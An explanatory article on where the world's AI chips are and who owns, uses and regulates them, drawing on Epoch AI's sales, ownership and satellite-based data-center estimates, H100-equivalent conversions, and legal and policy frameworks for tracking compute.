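# Where the world's AI chips are and whose rules they fall under

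## What does it mean to count AI chips by country?

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips, which they install by the thousand in data centers. The geography of AI compute covers where these chips are, who owns them and which governments have authority over them. "AI compute" means the chips' combined processing capacity, not counting ordinary servers in the same buildings. Most of it is in the United States, with China second. Beyond that, the answers depend a good deal on what researchers count. No complete register exists, so they work from company accounts, satellite images and customs records.

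### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training AI models (adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well) or for inference (running the finished model). Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips have circuits built to do this.

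*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist to decide doubtful cases. A chip must handle the short number formats common in AI training, have dedicated matrix-multiplication units and very fast memory, and have been used to train a notable model. Some cases remain unclear. Pilz and colleagues hesitated over China's Sunway OceanLight supercomputer, whose processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs, but included it. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes many of the estimates in this field, excludes gaming GPUs, although some AI practitioners use them.

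A server typically holds four or eight AI chips alongside ordinary processors. A GPU cluster is a group of many servers, whatever their make of chip, joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Pilz and colleagues call a large cluster an AI supercomputer if it is all on one campus and, when it starts up, has at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. An AI data center is the building or campus that houses such clusters, including its power supply and cooling.

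In March 2025, xAI's Colossus led their list. It had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as 250,000 American homes. By November 2026, the largest AI data center was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### The H100-equivalent

Counting individual chips can hide large differences in computing power. Google groups its TPUs into pods. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 8,960 chips for a pod of the older v5p and 9,216 for a pod of the newer TPU7x, an increase of 3 percent. But Google rates the newer chip at five times the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the compute of a pod has grown about fivefold.

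Researchers therefore convert every make of chip to H100-equivalents (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in late 2022, that would match a given set of chips in rated 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI uses this formula:

H100e = (number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip) / 1.979e15

The divisor, 1.979 followed by fifteen decimal places' worth of magnitude (1,979 trillion), is the H100's own speed, and getting it right takes some care. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOPS in 8-bit format. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a teraFLOPS is a trillion of them per second. The figure carries an asterisk. According to the footnote in Nvidia's data sheet, starred figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the speed without it is half as high. Half of 3,958 is 1,979.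 (Confusingly, 1,979 also appears on the sheet itself, on the 16-bit line, where it is the speed *with* sparsity.)

Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers without sparsity because, as far as its staff know, most frontier training runs use them. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit speed instead.

Google rates one TPU7x chip at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 2.33, so each chip counts as 2.33 H100e, and a full pod of 9,216 chips counts as about 21,500. Dividing by Nvidia's starred figure instead would halve these counts.

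A common unit makes it possible to compare data centers that use different chips. For example, Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The unit leaves out memory, the speed chips reach in practice, and whether they are in one place. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory, 141 gigabytes against 80, so it counts as roughly one H100e. The unit also measures peak rated speed, but when Pilz and colleagues worked out how large a cluster a training run needs, they assumed it would deliver 40 percent of that speed. And 21,500 H100e in one cluster count the same in a national total as 21,500 spread over a thousand server rooms, though only the cluster is much use for a big training run. Other measures of performance give somewhat different national shares.

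Sources use the word "chip" for different units. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and its NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. A news story that mentions "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs, 100,000 if it is counting superchips, or 3.6 million if it is counting racks. In Epoch's experience, the writer usually means 50,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once announced shipments of six million Blackwell GPUs (the generation after the H100), but he counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a package as a GPU. The usual convention counts each package as one GPU, which gives three million.

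Electric power is the other common measure, partly because outsiders can see a data center's cooling equipment from above but not its chips. IT power is the power a site can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Converting it to compute requires knowing which chips the site uses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 21,500 of them need about 15 MW for the chips alone. The TPU7x pod with the same rated compute needs nearly 10 MW, according to a Google statement reported by xpu.pub, a website on processors.

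A data center's reported megawatts can also mean either the power for its computers (IT power) or the peak draw of the whole site. To convert IT power to peak site draw, Epoch multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A "100 MW data center" may therefore have anywhere from 71 to 100 MW for its computers.

### Shipments and installed stock

Shipments are the chips that sellers deliver in a given period, while installed stock is all the chips in place on a given date. Global estimates mostly start from shipments, because chip companies publish their revenue but data-center owners rarely publish their inventories.

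Estimating the stock of chips from shipments requires allowing for delay. Epoch generally dates a chip from when the seller books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the seller's immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers. Building, shipping and installing the server then takes weeks or months. When Epoch's researchers infer which chips a site contains, they assume a lag of one quarter.

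A three-month lag between delivery and installation can noticeably change a count of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If a stock of chips grows at that pace, the lag makes the delivered total 26 percent larger than the installed total.

Epoch puts a chip's working life at three to six years, so owners may have already scrapped some of the older chips in the count. But if the cumulative total doubles every nine months, chips delivered more than three years ago make up only one-sixteenth of it, so retirements have little effect on the count for now.

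Chips also move after delivery, which is a worse problem for a count by country than for a world total. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, holds license applications and export filings that show cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

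In-person inspections may not reveal where chips are either. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included setting up dummy servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors to see in place of the real machines.

### One server, four countries

Suppose a Japanese cloud company owns a server with eight Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and rents it to an AI developer in Shanghai. Malaysia is the host country, Japan is the owner's country, China is the user's country, and the United States is the country where the chips were designed.

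All four are reasonable answers to whose server it is, and each corresponds to a way of counting. Accurate customs records would put the server in Malaysia. A list by owner, such as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, would assign it to the Japanese company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate dataset on the compute that leading developers use, and counting that way would assign the server to the Shanghai firm. In a paper on compute sovereignty that circulates in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权*, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities distinguish three levels, which cover the territory where the compute is located, the nationality of the data center's owner and the nationality of the chip vendor, but not the user.

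The example is invented but realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Microsoft in turn rents some of its capacity from smaller clouds and passes it on to its own customers. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and screening against sanctions lists. A count of the chips in China therefore understates what Chinese developers can use.

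The user is the hardest of the four to identify. The contracts are often secret, and Epoch's researchers sometimes cannot tell who uses a data center even when they know the building well. The owner is a little easier to identify, though a developer or outside investors may own part of a site that people associate with one technology company.

The split matters in law because governments claim authority on more than one ground. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main ones: the territorial principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle, which gives it jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. In the invented example, Malaysia could claim jurisdiction over the server because it is in Malaysia, and Japan could claim jurisdiction over the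 server's owner because it is a Japanese company.

Such overlaps are common. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data-center projects outside the United States and looked up each project's operator, meaning the company that runs the facility or sells cloud services from it. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their total investment value. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, include planned projects, and lack an operator for 36 percent of the value. A legal claim also doesn't by itself give a government control, which depends on the government's power to enforce the claim and on whether the company cooperates.

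Governments can attach rules to different points in this arrangement:

- A transfer rule governs the sale or movement of AI chips, as an export control does.
- A facility rule makes the owner or operator of a cluster or data center report, register or obtain a license because of its AI compute.
- A customer rule determines whom a cloud provider may serve or must identify.
- A model rule binds AI developers or their models, often once the computation used in training passes a threshold.

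An American transfer rule could apply to the Malaysian server's chips from the time they leave the factory through any later resale. A facility rule would most naturally come from Malaysia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes, for example, that large compute providers report the locations of their AI data centers to their domestic regulators. A customer rule would require the Japanese company to know who its tenant is, and a model rule would apply to the tenant.

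Thresholds in rules for AI models use total FLOP, but chips are rated in FLOP per second, so converting between them requires a duration and a utilization rate. For example, a TPU7x pod running for 90 days at 40 percent of its rated speed would perform about 1.3e26 operations.

### Who wants the count, and for what

The most immediate use of a count by country is enforcing export controls. Avellar and Grunewald divide enforcement into checking where chips are, who has them and what they are used for. Investigators can use a national total to identify countries where more chips have arrived than the known data centers could plausibly hold, but the total cannot settle any single case.

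Governments also want to know whether their own researchers and companies can use AI hardware, and how much electricity it will need. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported on a census of 225 public cloud regions, each a group of large connected data centers. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI accelerators, but only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training AI. This kind of count shows where accelerators are available but little about how many there are, because a small installation and a very large one each count as one region.

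Governments would also need to know where the chips are if they decided that further AI development was too dangerous. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) proposes that they then prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and move all sizable clusters into monitored data centers. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could as a last resort cut the power and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Barnett thinks they could find the chips today, since a fairly small number of large data centers hold the vast majority of AI compute.

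Counting a high percentage of chips may not be enough for this purpose, however. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. In a world stock of ten million GPUs, a count that misses 1 percent leaves out 100,000, which could be enough to train one. Once a dangerous model exists, the problem gets much harder, because a few GPUs can run it and none of the methods for counting chips by country can reliably find a cluster that small.

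## How much AI compute exists, and who owns it?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. If recent growth continued, the total was probably around 40 million by September 2026. Both figures depend on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates quarterly deliveries from the main chip designers. Five American companies own most of this hardware. Their shares are less certain than the world total, because estimating them also requires guessing who bought which chips.

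### From revenue to chips

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold over 13 million H100 equivalents through 2025. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but unit sales only occasionally, so Epoch estimates unit sales from revenue.

Epoch AI starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data center division and keeps the part that Nvidia labels "compute", which leaves out most cables and switches. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion. A little of the compute revenue came from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99 percent of it as hardware. It then splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number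 to H100e.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in $11 billion from its new Blackwell generation. Epoch puts the price of the most common version at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which implies sales of 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the quarter's Blackwells add up to between 660,000 and 840,000 H100e. Epoch's model repeatedly draws prices and revenue splits at random from ranges like this one, then reports the median result and the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

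Price is a weak point because Nvidia no longer publishes list prices for its flagship chips. Estimates for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs range from $2.6 million (the bank HSBC) to $3.5 million (the chip research firm SemiAnalysis), or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of that pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and part may go to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch's researchers judged $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU about right, then widened the range at both ends, a step they call "somewhat unprincipled".

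Epoch's estimates can be checked against the sales totals through October 2025 given by Nvidia's chief executive. He said Nvidia had sold four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China, and his figure for Blackwell converts to three million by the usual way of counting. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined chip count is 2 percent below his, but its combined compute is about 7 percent below because a Blackwell GPU has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100.

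The Hopper part of this check is weaker than it looks. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that after the researchers fixed a bug in their Nvidia model, it produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had apparently sold. They then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to almost where it had been. This is a sensible use of a good disclosure, but it means the Hopper figures agree partly because the researchers adjusted the model to match.

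Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch bases its TPU estimates on Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Roughly 65 percent came from custom processors rather than networking chips, and Google probably accounted for about 90 percent of that, or $12 billion. Epoch estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making the chip, including silicon, memory and packaging. At a gross margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch estimates that a TPU7x costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and Google about $12,000 to buy.

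Neither company publishes how many TPUs of each generation it makes, so estimates of total TPU compute depend heavily on assumptions about the mix. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their assumptions after talking to experts, mainly to reflect production switching to new generations sooner. Their estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their estimate of total compute rose by 36 percent.

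The largest known error in Epoch AI's database concerned Amazon. The researchers had estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips (plausible range 2 to 3 million). They believed that two campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic held 1.3 million of them, and guessed that this was about half of the total. In February, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, the figure Epoch AI now uses. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds the rated speed of an H100, so the estimate was too high by the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. This was a large error for Amazon but less than 5 percent of the world total.

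AMD reports a single revenue figure for all its data center products, which include ordinary processors as well as AI chips. It has said that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch infers the chips' share of data center revenue from executives' remarks, and for some quarters its estimate ranges from 25 to 40 percent.

For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside estimates instead of revenue, and these estimates disagree widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips for 2025, while Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 for all Ascend chips, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for the year. Its 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 seems too narrow given how much the sources differ.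 Epoch has since added a second Chinese designer, Cambricon, which sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to less than 30,000 H100e.

Epoch leaves out chips from several smaller designers and programs, including Intel's Gaudi and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It thinks these make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute, though it describes most of its research on them as limited and shallow. Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

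Most of the database's 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two. The world total should be more accurate because some of the errors cancel, but a mistake in Nvidia's prices would affect two-thirds of the total.

### The total and its growth

Epoch AI's first published total, on January 8, 2026, was over 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that this hardware needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The total used Nvidia revenue data through October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and about 16 million one quarter earlier. Most of the increase from 15 to 20 million therefore comes from an extra quarter of sales, not a change in method.

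About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. This supports the shorter lag, although it doesn't count the time chips may spend at a server maker first.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had set off a rush for chips, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

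Epoch updated the sales database on November 24, 2026. Extrapolating from the growth rate gives a rough total for that year. Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold per year, the next three quarters added about 19 million, bringing the cumulative total to nearly 40 million at the end of September 2026 and about 50 million at the end of December. Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that 8-bit compute capacity was growing 2.6-fold in a year. If that describes the cumulative stock, the 16 million H100e of September 2025 would have become about 42 million by September 2026, which is similar to the first estimate.

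AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that wrote a detailed scenario of AI's near future, reaches a similar estimate by a different method. It examined bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and projected that AI compute would grow tenfold from March 2025 to December 2027, to 100 million H100e. That implies a stock of about 10 million in March 2025. Projecting Epoch's 20 million back from the end of 2025 to March at the same growth rate also gives about 10 million.

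With growth this fast, any estimate of a country's share is soon out of date. If the stock grows 2.5-fold per year, 60 percent of all the AI compute ever sold is less than a year old. A country that received few chips before 2026 and many since would barely show up in a count that stops at the end of 2025.

### Who bought the chips

Epoch's ownership dataset divides the same chips among companies. Through 2025, Epoch attributes all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. For AMD, it relies on estimates from 2024 that most of the chips went to Meta and Microsoft, and extends them to 2025 with less confidence.

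Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners because the company sells to so many customers, often through server makers. Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, but it has changed which customers it counts. In most quarters it referred to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, it reported slightly over 50 percent for "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. The figure hardly changed even with Meta included, so the other four companies' combined share had fallen.

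The researchers use analysts' estimates to divide up that half. The research firm Omdia, for instance, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. The researchers then compare the implied purchases with each company's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which is hard to believe of a company investing heavily in AI. The researchers therefore raise their estimate of Meta's share to 13 percent.

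| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 | Capital spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | about $110 billion |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | $72 billion |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | highest of the five, but includes warehouses |
| Google | 8% | 9% | about $90 billion |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% | about $35 billion |

Counting the other makes of chip as well, Epoch AI estimates that these five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned far more than any of the others, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

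A newsletter from Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share of AI compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent in 2024, but the share is uncertain by at least a few points. The increase is also uncertain because Epoch counts Nvidia chips from 2022 but TPUs only from 2023, so the 2024 figure leaves out TPUs that Google already had. Including them would raise the 2024 figure and make the increase smaller.

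Besides the hyperscalers and the Chinese companies, Epoch AI names xAI, whose two large data centers in Memphis held about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. That leaves about a fifth of the world total, or 4 million H100e, with no named owner in the main categories. Most of this is in Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies focused on AI are the most important group among the remaining owners. The largest is CoreWeave, with 850 MW of data center capacity, and there are dozens more. Other owners include businesses that run their own models and government laboratories.

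The unassigned fifth also includes "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for AI computing that governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. These made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies rather than states seem to own most of them, so they overlap with the smaller cloud companies. The compute that belongs to neither American nor Chinese companies must be mostly in this unassigned fifth, which leaves a gap in any count by country.

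Ownership will probably get harder to track. Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic in 2026, so Epoch can no longer assume that every TPU belongs to Google. Outside investors are also paying for more of the hardware. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has teamed up with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, starting with $35 billion for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project.

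### What company accounts show

The hyperscalers' audited accounts are a limited guide to where their chips are. The companies regularly report capital spending, but Epoch AI notes that they do not say how much of it goes to AI, let alone to chips. The totals are also hard to compare. A large minority of Amazon's spending goes to its retail business, while Oracle leases its data centers, so the "vast majority" of its spending is on computing equipment. Google spent $12 to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, but that figure comes from Broadcom's accounts, not Google's.

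Company accounts give little information about which countries the chips are in. American accounting rules generally require a public company to report how much of its long-lived assets are in the United States and how much are abroad, and to name a foreign country if the amount there is material. But this category includes land, buildings and equipment of every kind, and the reported value of the buildings and equipment falls as they age. An investor can therefore see roughly how much property a company has abroad, but not how much of it is GPU clusters.

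Companies sometimes announce numbers of chips. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy about 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, though it never confirmed that it had. That figure and Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips are both company-wide. Companies less often say how many chips are at one site, but Amazon confirmed in October 2025 that its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500,000.

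### Owners, locations and users

The five hyperscalers' 71 percent of AI compute includes chips outside the United States, since Epoch credits a Microsoft data center in Europe to Microsoft. The share located in the United States could be very different, because American companies account for so much of the data-center investment abroad.

The companies that own the chips are not necessarily the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This estimate divides the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI said it had by the power that each kind of Nvidia chip needs, assuming the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gives 1.64 million.

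The evidence on the other developers is weaker. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo about the company that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. That figure suggests Anthropic had somewhat over 1 million H100e. xAI probably had 600,000 to 700,000.

Epoch AI estimates that these three developers together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to install. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab may have used another 15 percent, if each used about half of its parent company's chips, an assumption Epoch calls a "first-pass guess". So the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems for advertising and social media, models from smaller developers, and image, audio and scientific models.

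Rules covering only those five developers would therefore have missed more than half of the world's AI compute at that time. Those developers' share may be higher now, because OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold per year while the world total tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster.

Compute can also move to a new user without changing owners. In 2026, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to Anthropic. That moved about 300,000 H100e from xAI to Anthropic in a count by user, but did not affect counts by owner or country.

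## What do databases of clusters and data centers show?

Chip sales and company accounts show how much AI compute exists and roughly who owns it, but not where it is. To locate it, researchers have to identify sites, estimate the compute at each and add up the results by country. The most widely repeated result is that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent. Pilz and colleagues calculated those shares for March 2025 from their dataset of GPU clusters. Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset, has since replaced it with a database of AI data centers that relies heavily on satellite images. The old dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and the new database covers about 45 percent.

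### Where the 75 percent comes from

Pilz and colleagues looked for clusters mainly on the web. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They also searched year by year for each country ("Albania AI supercomputer"). The searches found more than 20,000 web pages. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the name and chip count of every cluster the pages mentioned, and had about 2,500 candidates after merging duplicates.

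The researchers then checked the candidates by hand. They added clusters from existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and two analysts searched in Chinese for Chinese systems. Epoch staff rechecked more than 500 important entries, including unusually large systems and most of the Chinese ones.

The full dataset had 825 entries, but the country shares use only 470 of them. Pilz and colleagues left out 113 planned clusters that were not yet running, 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might have been spread over several sites, and 15 that were too doubtful.

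They measured the 75 and 15 percent in 16-bit operations per second. They also published totals in H100e, and these make China's share look smaller:

| Host | 16-bit operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1e20 | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9e20 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6e19 | 50,000 |

China has 16 percent of the compute in these three places by the 16-bit measure but 11 percent in H100e. Dividing China's 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 96,000, not far below the 110,000 H100e in the table. The conversion to H100e therefore apparently used the 16-bit speed for most of the Chinese compute, which likely explains the lower share. Either the chips have no faster 8-bit mode or nobody had published their 8-bit speed. Pilz and colleagues note that Chinese announcements often give a performance figure without saying which number format it refers to.

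The bigger problem is that the dataset covers only a small part of the world's AI chips. Public reports suggested that chip companies had made 9.6 to 13.1 million by 2025, and the operational clusters in the dataset contained about 1.2 million. A single site can shift the national shares in a sample that small. Colossus made up nearly a quarter of the American total, and without it the US share would have been about 70 percent and China's about 19 percent.

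Coverage was also uneven. The dataset had 43 percent of the H100s that Meta was thought to own, but about 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It had less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Cloud companies have little reason to advertise chips they install for their own use, whereas Nvidia and AMD want to publicize their customers' projects. If American companies keep most of their chips in the United States, these gaps probably cause the dataset to understate the US share.

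Other gaps make China's share too low. Nvidia designed a slower chip called the H20 for sale in China, and Pilz and colleagues cite a report that the company would sell about a million of them. Their analysis includes no H20s that they could identify, though some may be in clusters whose owners reported a total speed without naming the chip. An H20 has about one-seventh of an H100's rated speed, so a million would come to roughly 140,000 H100e, more than all the Chinese clusters in the table combined.

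Pilz and colleagues think their country shares are fairly robust despite all this, because they could check them against other data. But they found an outside total only for China, from the market research firm IDC. Their dataset covered 10 percent of IDC's total for China in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. If coverage of one country can double in a year, its share can rise considerably even if no new chips are installed. And if coverage was 20 percent in China but closer to 10 percent elsewhere, the dataset overstates China's share.

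Outsiders cannot easily check the Chinese entries. The public version of the dataset omits their names and links and rounds their values to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips appears as 10,000. Pilz and colleagues also did not publish their method for finding Chinese clusters. They say that after earlier public reports cited Chinese websites, some of the pages lost content or began to contain malware.

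Epoch AI now labels the dataset "deprecated" and refers readers to its data centers database instead. The 75/15 split is too old to use as a current figure. Based on the sales estimates, the world's AI compute grew about fourfold between March 2025 and September 2026, so most of it didn't exist when Pilz and colleagues did their count.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

The newer database counts data centers rather than clusters. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, that run AI chips and share a hardware owner or operator. The buildings need not be networked together, so a single training run may not be able to use all of a site's compute.

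According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a third-party database. *The New York Times*, for example, first alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew that some were in Madison County but not exactly where, so they searched satellite images of the county. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A search sometimes turns up other sites, as when the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

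From above, an AI data center looks a lot like a warehouse. The researchers tell the two apart by the equipment outside the building: cooling units (which look like boxes with fans on top), rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often in its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

The cooling equipment also gives away the size of the data center. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the owner has to install enough cooling to remove it. Epoch's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They count the units on a site and apply this formula:

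IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from things other than computers, such as power supplies and lights.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. This is close to the figure in a permit document, 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. A data center's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its peak draw. Epoch usually assumes that peak draw is 1.2 times IT power for Google, which puts the Omaha building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW.

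The next step is to work out which chips are inside. A few owners say, but for most sites Epoch infers it from who owns the building and when it opened. A Google data center that opened in early 2026 probably contains the two TPU generations that Google was then buying, while a Microsoft data center from the spring of 2025 probably contains Nvidia B200s. The number of chips then follows from the power:

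Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

Public figures for a building in Norway that the American cloud company CoreWeave leases show how Epoch estimates chip counts from power capacity. The developer had announced a 42 MW facility, satellite images suggested that it was running by July 2025, and Epoch assumes that CoreWeave rents all of it and fills it with B200s. A B200 in Nvidia's rack-sized servers draws up to 1,200 watts. Epoch multiplies this by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the hardware, which gives about 2,090 watts per chip, so 42 MW is enough for about 20,100 chips. Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch's data file in September, lists 20,096 chips, equivalent to 50,773 H100e at about 2.53 H100e each.

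The same file lists an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei, in northern China, with 169 MW of IT power and 213,211 H20 chips. It has four times as much power as the Norwegian building but only 31,885 H100e, because the H20 is so slow by this measure. If it contained B200s instead, it would have about 204,000 H100e, more than six times as much. For a Chinese site, a wrong guess about the chips can therefore matter much more than a miscounted row of fans. (H100e also undersells the H20 somewhat. Pilz and colleagues point out that it runs some finished models about as well as an H100, thanks to its fast memory.)

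Satellite images also help show when a site starts operating. In December 2025, images of Zhangbei showed new cooling units on a second group of three buildings. The units looked finished, but some had snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a running unit would have melted. Epoch didn't count those buildings as operating until January 2026.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch's power estimates seem quite good. Epoch has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, Epoch compared the model's estimates with reference values, such as estimates from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. But the researchers had tuned the model on these same cases, and the errors were larger before tuning, so these results are weaker evidence of accuracy than similar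 results on new sites would be.

Epoch thinks that 80 percent of the IT power estimates in its database are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, the true figure for a site estimated at 500 MW would usually be between about 360 and 700 MW. Some sites are much better documented. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch has six sources, including company statements, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. These give a total power per building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

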